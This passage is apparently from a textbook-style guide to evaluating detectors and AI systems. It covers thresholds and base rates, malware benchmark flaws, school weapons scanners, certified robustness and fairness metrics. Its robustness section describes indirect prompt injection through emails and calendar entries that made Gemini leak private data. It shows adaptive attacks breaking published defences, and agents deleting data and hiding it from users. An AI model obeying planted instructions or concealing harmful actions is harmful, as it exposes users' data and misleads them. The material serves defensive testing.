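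For a detector already assigned to a job, recall at a fixed false positive rate is usually more useful than the area under either curve. It measures the share of threats the detector catches at a false alarm rate the security team can handle. In the hardware comparison, the best tool found 55.6% of the malicious elements while raising at most 11 false alarms among 11,392 elements. The measurement needs many harmless examples. With only 10,000 harmless attachments, a false positive rate of 0.01% corresponds to a single false alarm, so one more would double the estimate and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

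### Choosing a threshold by cost

If a company can estimate what each kind of error costs, it can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost per day = misses × cost per miss + false alarms × cost per false alarm.

Suppose the attachment detector has three possible thresholds and each false alarm costs $15 in analyst time. These illustrative figures leave out the time spent on true alerts, which differs little between thresholds.

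| Threshold | Recall | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Daily cost at $1,000 per miss | Daily cost at $10,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 | 1,000 | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 5 | 100 | $6,500 | $51,500 |
| High | 80% | 20 | 10 | $20,150 | $200,150 |

The middle threshold is cheapest if a miss costs $1,000, and the low threshold is cheapest if a miss costs $10,000. Each day, the low threshold catches four more threats than the middle one but adds 900 false alarms, which cost $13,500 in total. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one therefore saves money only if the average miss costs more than $3,375.

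The average cost of a miss may be very uncertain. Most missed attachments cause no harm, perhaps because nobody opens them, while a few lead to a serious breach. If one miss in 1,000 causes a breach costing $5 million, the average miss costs $5,000 and the low threshold is best. If it is one in 2,000, the average is $2,500 and the middle threshold is best. Few companies could say which frequency is right. Reporting the switching point of $3,375 per miss is more honest than presenting one threshold as optimal, because it lets managers see what they are assuming.

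The measurement plan allows one miss per 100 threats and 100 false alarms a day, and none of the three thresholds meets both limits. The low threshold produces too many false alarms, and the other two miss too many threats. The company needs a better detector, or has to accept that one of its limits was unrealistic.

### Faults that inflate test results

All these calculations rely on measured error rates, and several common faults in test design make those rates look better than they are. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) studied two of these faults using two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. The dataset contained 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, in line with estimates of the proportion among Android apps, which ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

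The usual test at the time was cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. A detector tested this way may have been trained on apps newer than the ones in the test. Its training data probably also included programs very similar to the malware in the test, because malware comes in families of similar programs. In real use, new families keep appearing. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore also trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

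They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last two rows below give calculated values for a program that flags every app.

| Test | Malware in test set | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, with 90% malware in both | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
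| Flag every app | 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Flag every app | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Testing the detectors only on samples newer than their training data lowered DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Raising the share of malware in the test set to an unrealistic 90% hid the entire decline, with both detectors scoring about 0.95. A detector that flagged every sample as malware would score the same on that test set.

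A subtler fault arises when the harmless apps and the malware come from different periods. A detector can then separate them by signs of age, such as whether an app uses a recently introduced programming function, without recognising malware. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that regular retraining helps counter a detector's loss of accuracy over time but does not guarantee stable results.

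Duplicates and near-duplicates can inflate test scores even when dates are irrelevant. Abbasi and colleagues cite work on agent security in which random splits raised AUROC by up to 25.8 points compared with splits that kept each task entirely in training or entirely in testing. In their own experiments, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance when they trained it on a different one. Repeated attack phrases and text templates could separate the classes within each benchmark, so the high score was weak evidence that the detector recognised hijacking.

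Uncertain labelling is the hardest fault to remove. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on, because including them could have unfairly disadvantaged some detectors. The choice is defensible, but the excluded apps are probably among the hardest to classify, and a detector in use has to deal with them.

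When threats are rare, even tiny labelling errors matter. Suppose the labels wrongly mark one harmless attachment in 10,000 as malicious. A day's data would then contain 100 real threats and 100 harmless attachments labelled as threats, so a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 50%. The labels have to be more accurate than the detector under test, which is a problem when they come from other detectors or from an automated judge. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites an example from network security, where correcting errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset changed detectors' measured performance.

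### Do these faults persist?

Researchers have known about these problems for years. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends Arp and colleagues' list of ten pitfalls, which includes inaccurate labels, neglect of the base rate, and data snooping (training on information that would not be available in practice).

These faults are still common. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that included both normal and malicious or anomalous cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the eleven studies varied that share. Their search was not systematic, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. *EXE-Bench* (2026) finds that evaluations of AI-based Windows malware detectors mostly ignore changes over time and choose thresholds inconsistently.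 *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) describes an Android dataset, MalNet, in which only about 6% of the apps are harmless, roughly the reverse of real app stores.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) has a better design. It uses a published test set that is half malware, but adds a second analysis at more realistic ratios, including about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones. For a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, that change alone would lower precision from 99% to 64%. At the attachment detector's base rate, precision would be 1%. The study keeps all training files older than all test files, and runs one random split to measure how much random splitting inflates the results. It also sets the target false positive rates before anyone scores the test set, so the researchers can't pick whichever looks best afterwards.

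### Weapons detectors in schools and stations

AI weapons scanners are a useful test case because independent bodies have examined some of them in use. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are supposed to ignore harmless belongings. In 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Evolv had made deceptive claims about them. According to the complaint, in October 2022 a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and when the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. These are allegations, which Evolv and the FTC resolved with a settlement, but they illustrate the threshold trade-off.

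The FTC's announcement does not define "false alarm rate". A rate of 50% could mean that half of all alerts were false, which might have given staff little extra work, or that the scanner flagged half of all harmless students, in which case a school of 1,000 would have had to search about 500 people every morning. Buyers need to know the denominator to interpret such a figure.

The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that New York's trial of Evolv scanners in the subway produced 118 false positives in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife came from an alert, precision was about 9%, and the scanners flagged about 4% of the people without a weapon. Recall can't be calculated from these counts because they don't include the weapons the scanners missed.

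Omnilert's system scans video from ordinary security cameras for guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, connected it to more than 7,000 cameras. If the system checked one image per camera per second, it would process about 600 million images a day, and even one false alarm per 100 million images would mean six false alarms a day. The state's inspector general for education investigated after a false alarm at Kenwood High School in October 2025. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts the service passed on over two years, fewer than 1% warranted a police response.

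In a lawsuit, four students cite the inspector general's report to claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures don't quite support that, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether a replica gun counts as a true positive depends on whether the detector's stated job is to find gun-shaped objects or dangerous people. The students also say that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun in the Kenwood case. The model's score matches the real chance of a gun only if about 90% of alerts with that score turn out to be guns.

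Omnilert's system was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old classmate. The software raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras running it, as the company confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A test that measures recall only on images of visible guns would leave this case out. A school needs to know what share of all guns brought onto the site the system detects, which can be far lower than recall on visible guns. Undark also found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real settings.

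### Human review is part of the detector

Vendors often answer complaints about false alarms by pointing to the people who check them. Reviewers can help enormously, but they make errors of their own. Suppose analysts correctly dismiss 98% of the attachment detector's false alarms and wrongly dismiss 10% of the real threats it flags:

| Measure | Detector alone | Detector and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
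| Threats caught per day | 99 | 89 |
| False alarms acted on per day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Recall | 99% | 89% |
| Precision | 9% | 82% |

The company now misses 11 threats a day, and the detector had flagged ten of them. It would gain more from helping its reviewers than from improving the detector's recall.

Reviewing 1,099 alerts a day at five minutes each takes about 92 hours, which is the daily work of roughly a dozen full-time analysts. A team with time for only 200 alerts, chosen at random, would review about 18 of the 99 flagged threats. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first should do better, but the team would still fall short of the detector's advertised recall. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. One Pennsylvania high school turned off its AI weapons detector because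 it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

Human reviewers can also approve a false alarm. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) describes a ZeroEyes system that sends alerts to human analysts before anyone calls the school or the police, but the school still locked down after the system flagged the clarinet.

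At Kenwood, armed police responded to a false alarm that human reviewers had already cancelled. Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m., and school safety officials had cancelled it by 7:06 p.m. At 7:17 p.m. the principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer. Police arrived at 7:23 p.m. and drew their guns on a student who had been eating crisps. The students' lawsuit says that officers handcuffed and searched them. According to the Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general found that a user who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the original alert. Investigators could not verify that administrators had attended training on the system, because nobody produced attendance logs.

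A school district could find that weakness by running drills that include a cancelled alert, and by counting how many times each school year the outcome it most wants to avoid occurs, such as armed police confronting an unarmed student. Testing Omnilert's software on stored images could not have revealed the weakness, and neither could testing whether the safety officials judge images correctly, since they did.

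The company with the attachment detector can test its analysts by slipping known malicious files into their normal queue. The test has to use the normal queue because an analyst who expects half the files in a training exercise to be malicious may catch nearly all of them, then miss many more on an ordinary day when ten out of eleven alerts are false.

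## Measuring robustness to changed conditions and to attack

Known malicious files slipped into a queue show how the detector and its analysts handle threats the company already has. Next month's mail will differ, partly because working habits and software change and partly because attackers adapt. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up under such differences. It covers three questions, each with its own metric:

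| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Does performance hold when conditions change naturally? | Drop in performance, by condition |
| Does it hold under the worst small change to an input? | Accuracy under a bounded perturbation |
| Does it hold against an attacker who learns? | Attack success rate, for a stated attacker and budget |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. For example, a detector could handle every new file format and still miss a file that someone altered to evade it.

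### Natural change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those the system receives in use. Testers measure its effect by keeping the system and its threshold fixed, changing one condition at a time and recording the drop in performance. The changed inputs can be real, such as mail from a newly acquired office, or artificial, such as blurred images or timeouts in an agent's tools. Artificial changes are easy to make, and testers can increase them in steps until performance collapses.

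The test that trained Android malware detectors on 2014 apps and ran them on later ones was a shift test in which the condition was time. For the attachment detector, a set of illustrative results might look like this:

| Condition | Recall | Drop | Misses per 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mail | 99% | | 1 |
| Emails in a language absent from training | 97% | 2 points | 3 |
| New file format | 90% | 9 points | 10 |
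| Malware six months newer than the training data | 80% | 19 points | 20 |

A drop in recall from 99% to 97% triples the number of misses. But if the new format makes up 5% of threats and the rest resemble current mail, overall recall barely changes, falling only to 98.9%. Testers should also report the false positive rate for each condition, because unfamiliar harmless files may set off more alerts at the same threshold.

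A shift test covers only the changes somebody thought of. It also assumes that nobody controls the mix of conditions. An attacker who discovers that the system is weaker on the new format will send everything in that format, and recall will fall to 90%.

### The worst small change

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that an adversary can alter the output of almost any undefended machine learning model by making a tiny change to its input. Random noise rarely produces such a change, so a corruption test can miss this weakness.

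The usual metric is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly both as given and after any change up to a stated size r. Testers can't try every possible change, but they can find upper and lower limits. Running an attack gives an upper limit, because a stronger attack might break more inputs, and a mathematical certificate gives a lower limit. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images, an attack causes errors on another 40% of all images, and a certificate covers 30% of all images. Its adversarial accuracy is then between 30% and 55%.

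Randomized smoothing is a leading method of certification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for it. The size of a change here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Certifying one image takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.
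2. Classify every copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common class.
3. Using fresh noisy copies, compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The formula works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the original class is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This bound is above one half when d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the most common class cannot change within that distance.

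For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", then p is at least about 98.7% with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.1. If all 10,000 copies agreed, R would still be only about 1.6, because the sample is too small to support a higher p. If 100,000 copies all agreed, R would be about 1.9. According to the 2024 paper, the method's main weakness is the time needed for prediction and certification.

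### What a certificate leaves out

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct under any change to the image with an L2 norm below 0.5. The other 51% were wrong or uncertified, though some of the uncertified answers may still withstand every such change.

A norm of 0.5 is small: spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, it changes each value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The certificate does not cover a rotated sign or a large sticker if the change in pixel values exceeds R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that with standard Gaussian noise, the certified region is always a ball around the input. It also cites several negative results that point to a trade-off between the accuracy of smoothed models and their robustness.

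The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it and then deploys the original model has no guarantee. It also covers only whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the certificate is probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to about 1,000 of a million certificates could be invalid, which matters to anyone trying to show a failure rate of one in a million.

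These certificates are little help with language models because they cover only small changes, measured in pixel values or words, and an attacker can replace a whole email. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write that formal worst-case guarantees remain limited to small models in toy settings. That is a fair description of AI agents, but it is too sweeping for image classifiers, given the ImageNet result.

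### Attack success rate

The main attack on agents is hijacking through planted instructions, also called indirect prompt injection. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI systems, lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where attackers can plant these instructions. Testers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate is meaningful only if testers state the type of attacker and the number of attempts.

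Published attack success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much these details matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts.

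The two tests differed in more than the attackers' skill, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the competition's average included every failed experiment by every beginner, so it is not an upper bound on what the best participant could do. Dziemian and colleagues do call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, while real attackers usually know less.

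### Why one attempt is not enough

An input with a 0.1% chance of producing unwanted behaviour will almost certainly pass a single test, but over 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Real attackers can succeed more often than this, because they learn from each refusal.

The number of attempts per scenario can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking agent A in any scenario, while agent B always breaks in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. With one attempt per scenario, A looks better because it breaks in 1% of scenarios, compared with 2% for B. With 100 independent attempts per scenario, A breaks in 63% of scenarios, while B still breaks in 2%.

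The Opus 4.5 results suggest that its scenarios also varied in difficulty. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Applying this calculation to an average rate overstates the danger when some targets are much harder than others, and can understate it when the attacker learns between tries. Testers therefore have to measure success at the number of tries they care about.

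Researchers often compare attack success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The study sampled 392 answers per harmful request for the new attack but only one for the older attack. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

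They also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The original study reported 31% with one try per request and 88% for its best specialised attack. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks may come from repeated tries.

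Broadwater also ran a shorter version of his safety test, with three answers per prompt instead of 100. On a scale where 1 is perfectly safe, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. But in the longer test, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8% on his broadest definition of failure. He concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. Asking for more answers makes an average more precise but doesn't change its expected value. The answers in the longer run imply scores of about 0.88 and 0.92 on the same scale. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap between the runs, so something besides the number of answers probably differed. Repetition does help identify prompts that fail occasionally. In all four models he tested, fewer prompts had a perfect record in the longer run. Repetition is also cheap.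 He estimates that for 225 prompts, going from 3 answers each to 50 raises the cost per model from $0.06 to $0.95.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test reuses a list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

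They used four kinds of attack: calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks proposed a text, scored how well it worked and used the score to improve the next one. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, assumed ample computing power and checked the successes by hand. Most defences fell to attacks with success rates above 90%. Three of the defences against hijacking had looked excellent under fixed attacks:

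| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mark which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Train the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate detectors that screen text for attacks did little better. Adaptive search evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. In one case, knowing about the defence raised the success rate from 76% to 95%. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

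Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these rates between defences, because the tests differed. The results show that determined attackers could break each defence, but not how often ordinary attackers would do so.

Google DeepMind saw a similar gap in its own models. Shi and colleagues planted text in an email or calendar event to make Gemini send out a user's private data. They had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. The fixed set used other tools, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adapting the attacks to the model. But Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated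 the model's robustness.

The calendar result may also reflect distribution shift, because the training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Each percentage is the success rate of a single planted text across many conversations, but developing that text took 2,160 practice queries. Reporting the attack budget as only "one attempt" would therefore leave out most of the attacker's work.

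Testers should run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the higher success rate, because adaptive attacks are not always stronger. In DeepMind's tests of eight defences on Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks matched or beat fixed ones in 16 of 24 combinations. Testers also need to develop new attacks for each new model. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once testers developed attacks for the new version.

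### The cost of a defence

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to run the same harmless tasks with the defence on and off. They should report the share of tasks the agent wrongly refuses and the change in its completion rate. Some of the tasks should resemble attacks, such as an email in which a real colleague asks for a file.

One defence that Shi and colleagues tested blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. When they set it to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the agent with a million daily tasks used this filter once per task, and 100 of those tasks carried such an attack, the filter would block about 10,000 harmless tasks a day and stop fewer than ten attacks.

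A warning not to reveal the user's private information, placed after the untrusted text, was a more effective defence. It cut the success rate of the strongest attack in the calendar scenario to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But some users want an agent to send their passport number to a travel agency, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning could prevent this. A test with no such requests would not reveal this drawback.

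Some defences may barely reduce a model's usefulness. After being trained to resist attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard, and Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that such training need not make a model less useful. A general leaderboard might not show a drop in performance on a particular kind of task, though, so an operator should test for one on its own mix of tasks.

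### What a robustness report must contain

A reader needs at least the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the success criterion, the defences switched on and the date. An illustrative report on the AI agent could record them like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the agent's tools and defences; cannot see the user's conversation |
| Preparation | Five testers for two weeks, with 2,000 practice queries per scenario |
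| Attempts | Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in each of 200 scenarios |
| Success criterion | Agent issues a delete command that the user did not request |
| Judge | Program checks the command log; people recheck every success and 500 failures |
| Defences | Separate results with the permission check on and off |
| Cost | Wrong refusals and completed tasks among 10,000 harmless tasks |
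| Date and versions | Test dates; versions of the model, defences and attack tools |

A stricter definition of a successful attack can lower the measured success rate without making the system safer. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final answer to the user, so an agent that deleted a database and admitted it would have passed.

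The setting and the defences can change the result just as much. According to the technology news site VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

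VentureBeat reports that the later Opus 4.8 had a single-attempt attack success rate in coding of 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. A rise from zero to 7% could mean a weaker model or a stronger attack, and readers can tell which only if the report lists the attack tools and their versions.

The judge's errors belong in the report too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

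measured rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failed attacks counted as successes × (1 − true rate)).

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of error on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The problem is worse when successes are rare, just as it was for the detector's labels when threats were rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%.

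### Attack success is not a failure rate in use

The failure rate from attacks depends on how often attacks arrive as well as on how often they work:

failures per task = share of tasks that carry an attack × share of those attacks that succeed.

For the second factor, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports a recent figure in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, where a single attempt on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Suppose attacks on the agent succeeded at that rate, one task in 10,000 carried an attack, and every successful attack deleted data. Attackers would cause one deletion about every five days, or 2 per 10 million tasks. That is more than 600 times the tolerable rate of 3 per 10 billion. If only one task in 10 million carried an attack, the agent would meet the limit.

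Few operators know how many attacks they receive, and the number will rise once attackers find something that works. The test figure also depends on which attacks the testers selected. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 3% of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, and a single query succeeded for 20% to 60% of its target behaviours, depending on the model. Neither figure comes from a sample of the attacks that agents face in deployment.

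Attack success rates can still help rank systems. In the 2025 competition, participants eventually made every model violate every policy tested, so a pass-or-fail result could not separate the models, but their attack success rates could. On the benchmark that Schneier cites, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for the best model from another company. This difference is a good reason to prefer Opus 5 for work on untrusted data, provided that both models faced equally well-adapted attacks and were scored by the same judge.

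The metric also exposes weak defences. An operator that learns that 96% of attacks succeed should stop relying on the defence, however rare attacks are. A low rate is less conclusive, because failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it unbreakable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. An operator could reasonably choose that agent over one that attackers had broken, but would still need other evidence to claim fewer than 3 deletions per 10 billion tasks.

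## Measuring bias and errors in small groups

The attachment detector's overall recall barely fell when it did worse on a new file format, because few threats used that format. An average can hide poor results for any small group of cases, such as emails in one language, so the measurement plan includes both error rates for each language.

When the groups are people, such comparisons become tests of fairness or bias. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* uses the term "demographic differential" instead, because "bias" has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

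### Five ways to compare groups

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default and flags those above a threshold. A positive case here is a person who defaults. For each group, the lender can calculate five things:

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged / everyone | Share of the group that the model flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of good borrowers that it flags |
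| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of defaulters that it misses |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who default |
| Calibration | defaulters with score s / everyone with score s | Should equal s, for every score |

If the model is calibrated in each group, one in five people with a stated risk of 20% will default, whichever group they belong to.

The selection rate is the only metric a lender can calculate without knowing who defaulted. A lender that rejects everyone it flags never learns which of them would have repaid, so it can't measure its false positive rate unless it lends to a random sample of them.

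### Why the metrics conflict

When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal precision and equal error rates. In the table below, half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B. The model can treat group B in two ways:

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same precision as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 | 200 |
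| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With the same error rates, a flag is right 80% of the time in group A but only half the time in group B. With the same precision, a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The general relation, with b as the base rate, is

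false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates (b), their false positive rates must differ. The only useful model for which this isn't true is one that raises no false alarms.

Calibrated scores have the same problem. Suppose a model gives every applicant a risk of either 20% or 60%, and both figures are exactly right in each group. The higher score goes to 500 of 1,000 people in group C and 100 of 1,000 in group D. If the lender flags everyone at 60%, it flags 33% of the good borrowers in group C and 5% of those in group D. It also misses 25% of the defaulters in group C and 75% of those in group D.

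### Which metric suits which use?

This conflict became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people had received a higher-risk label almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the black defendants.

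The argument for equal error rates is that people who will not reoffend have a strong claim to the same chance of being wrongly labelled, whatever their race. But error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. The scores for groups C and D were accurate and everyone faced the same threshold, yet the error rates were far apart. To equalise them, the lender would have to use different thresholds for people with the same risk or make its predictions worse.

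Defenders of calibration and precision argue that a score should mean the same thing no matter who is being scored, since a judge or loan officer who sees "60%" has to act on it. But a calibrated model can still be unfair. For example, a lender could ignore individual records and give everyone in a poor district the district's average risk. The scores would be calibrated for the district, but if that average were too high for a loan, all the good borrowers there would be turned down.

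Comparing selection rates is useful mainly when outcome records are biased, because selection rates do not depend on those records. If courts record arrests instead of offences, for example, heavier policing of one group raises its apparent base rate and distorts every metric that relies on the records. However, a company can equalise selection rates by choosing people at random from one group, without helping the people who deserved to be chosen.

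No metric is best for every use, so the choice should depend on the harm that errors would cause. When a flag leads to punishment, the false positive rate matters most to innocent people, and precision determines how strong a flag is as evidence. When the system grants access to something, wrongful refusals matter most. Calibration suits a risk score that a doctor weighs against other facts. If the outcome records are suspect, analysts should also report selection rates and try to get better records.

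### Face recognition in one-to-one checks

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for two photos. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A one-to-one check compares a person with a single claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. On a phone, a false non-match usually means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in.

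For the NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

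In the application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. For most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

False non-matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in mugshots, but in the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues link the difference to image quality, though the mugshot result may partly reflect the time between photos. Calling a system "less accurate" for a group is therefore ambiguous, because the group can have more false matches and fewer false non-matches at the same threshold.

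They also criticise studies that compare groups' false negative rates at equal false positive rates. A real system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so false positive rates differ between groups in use, and the comparison hides the larger gap.

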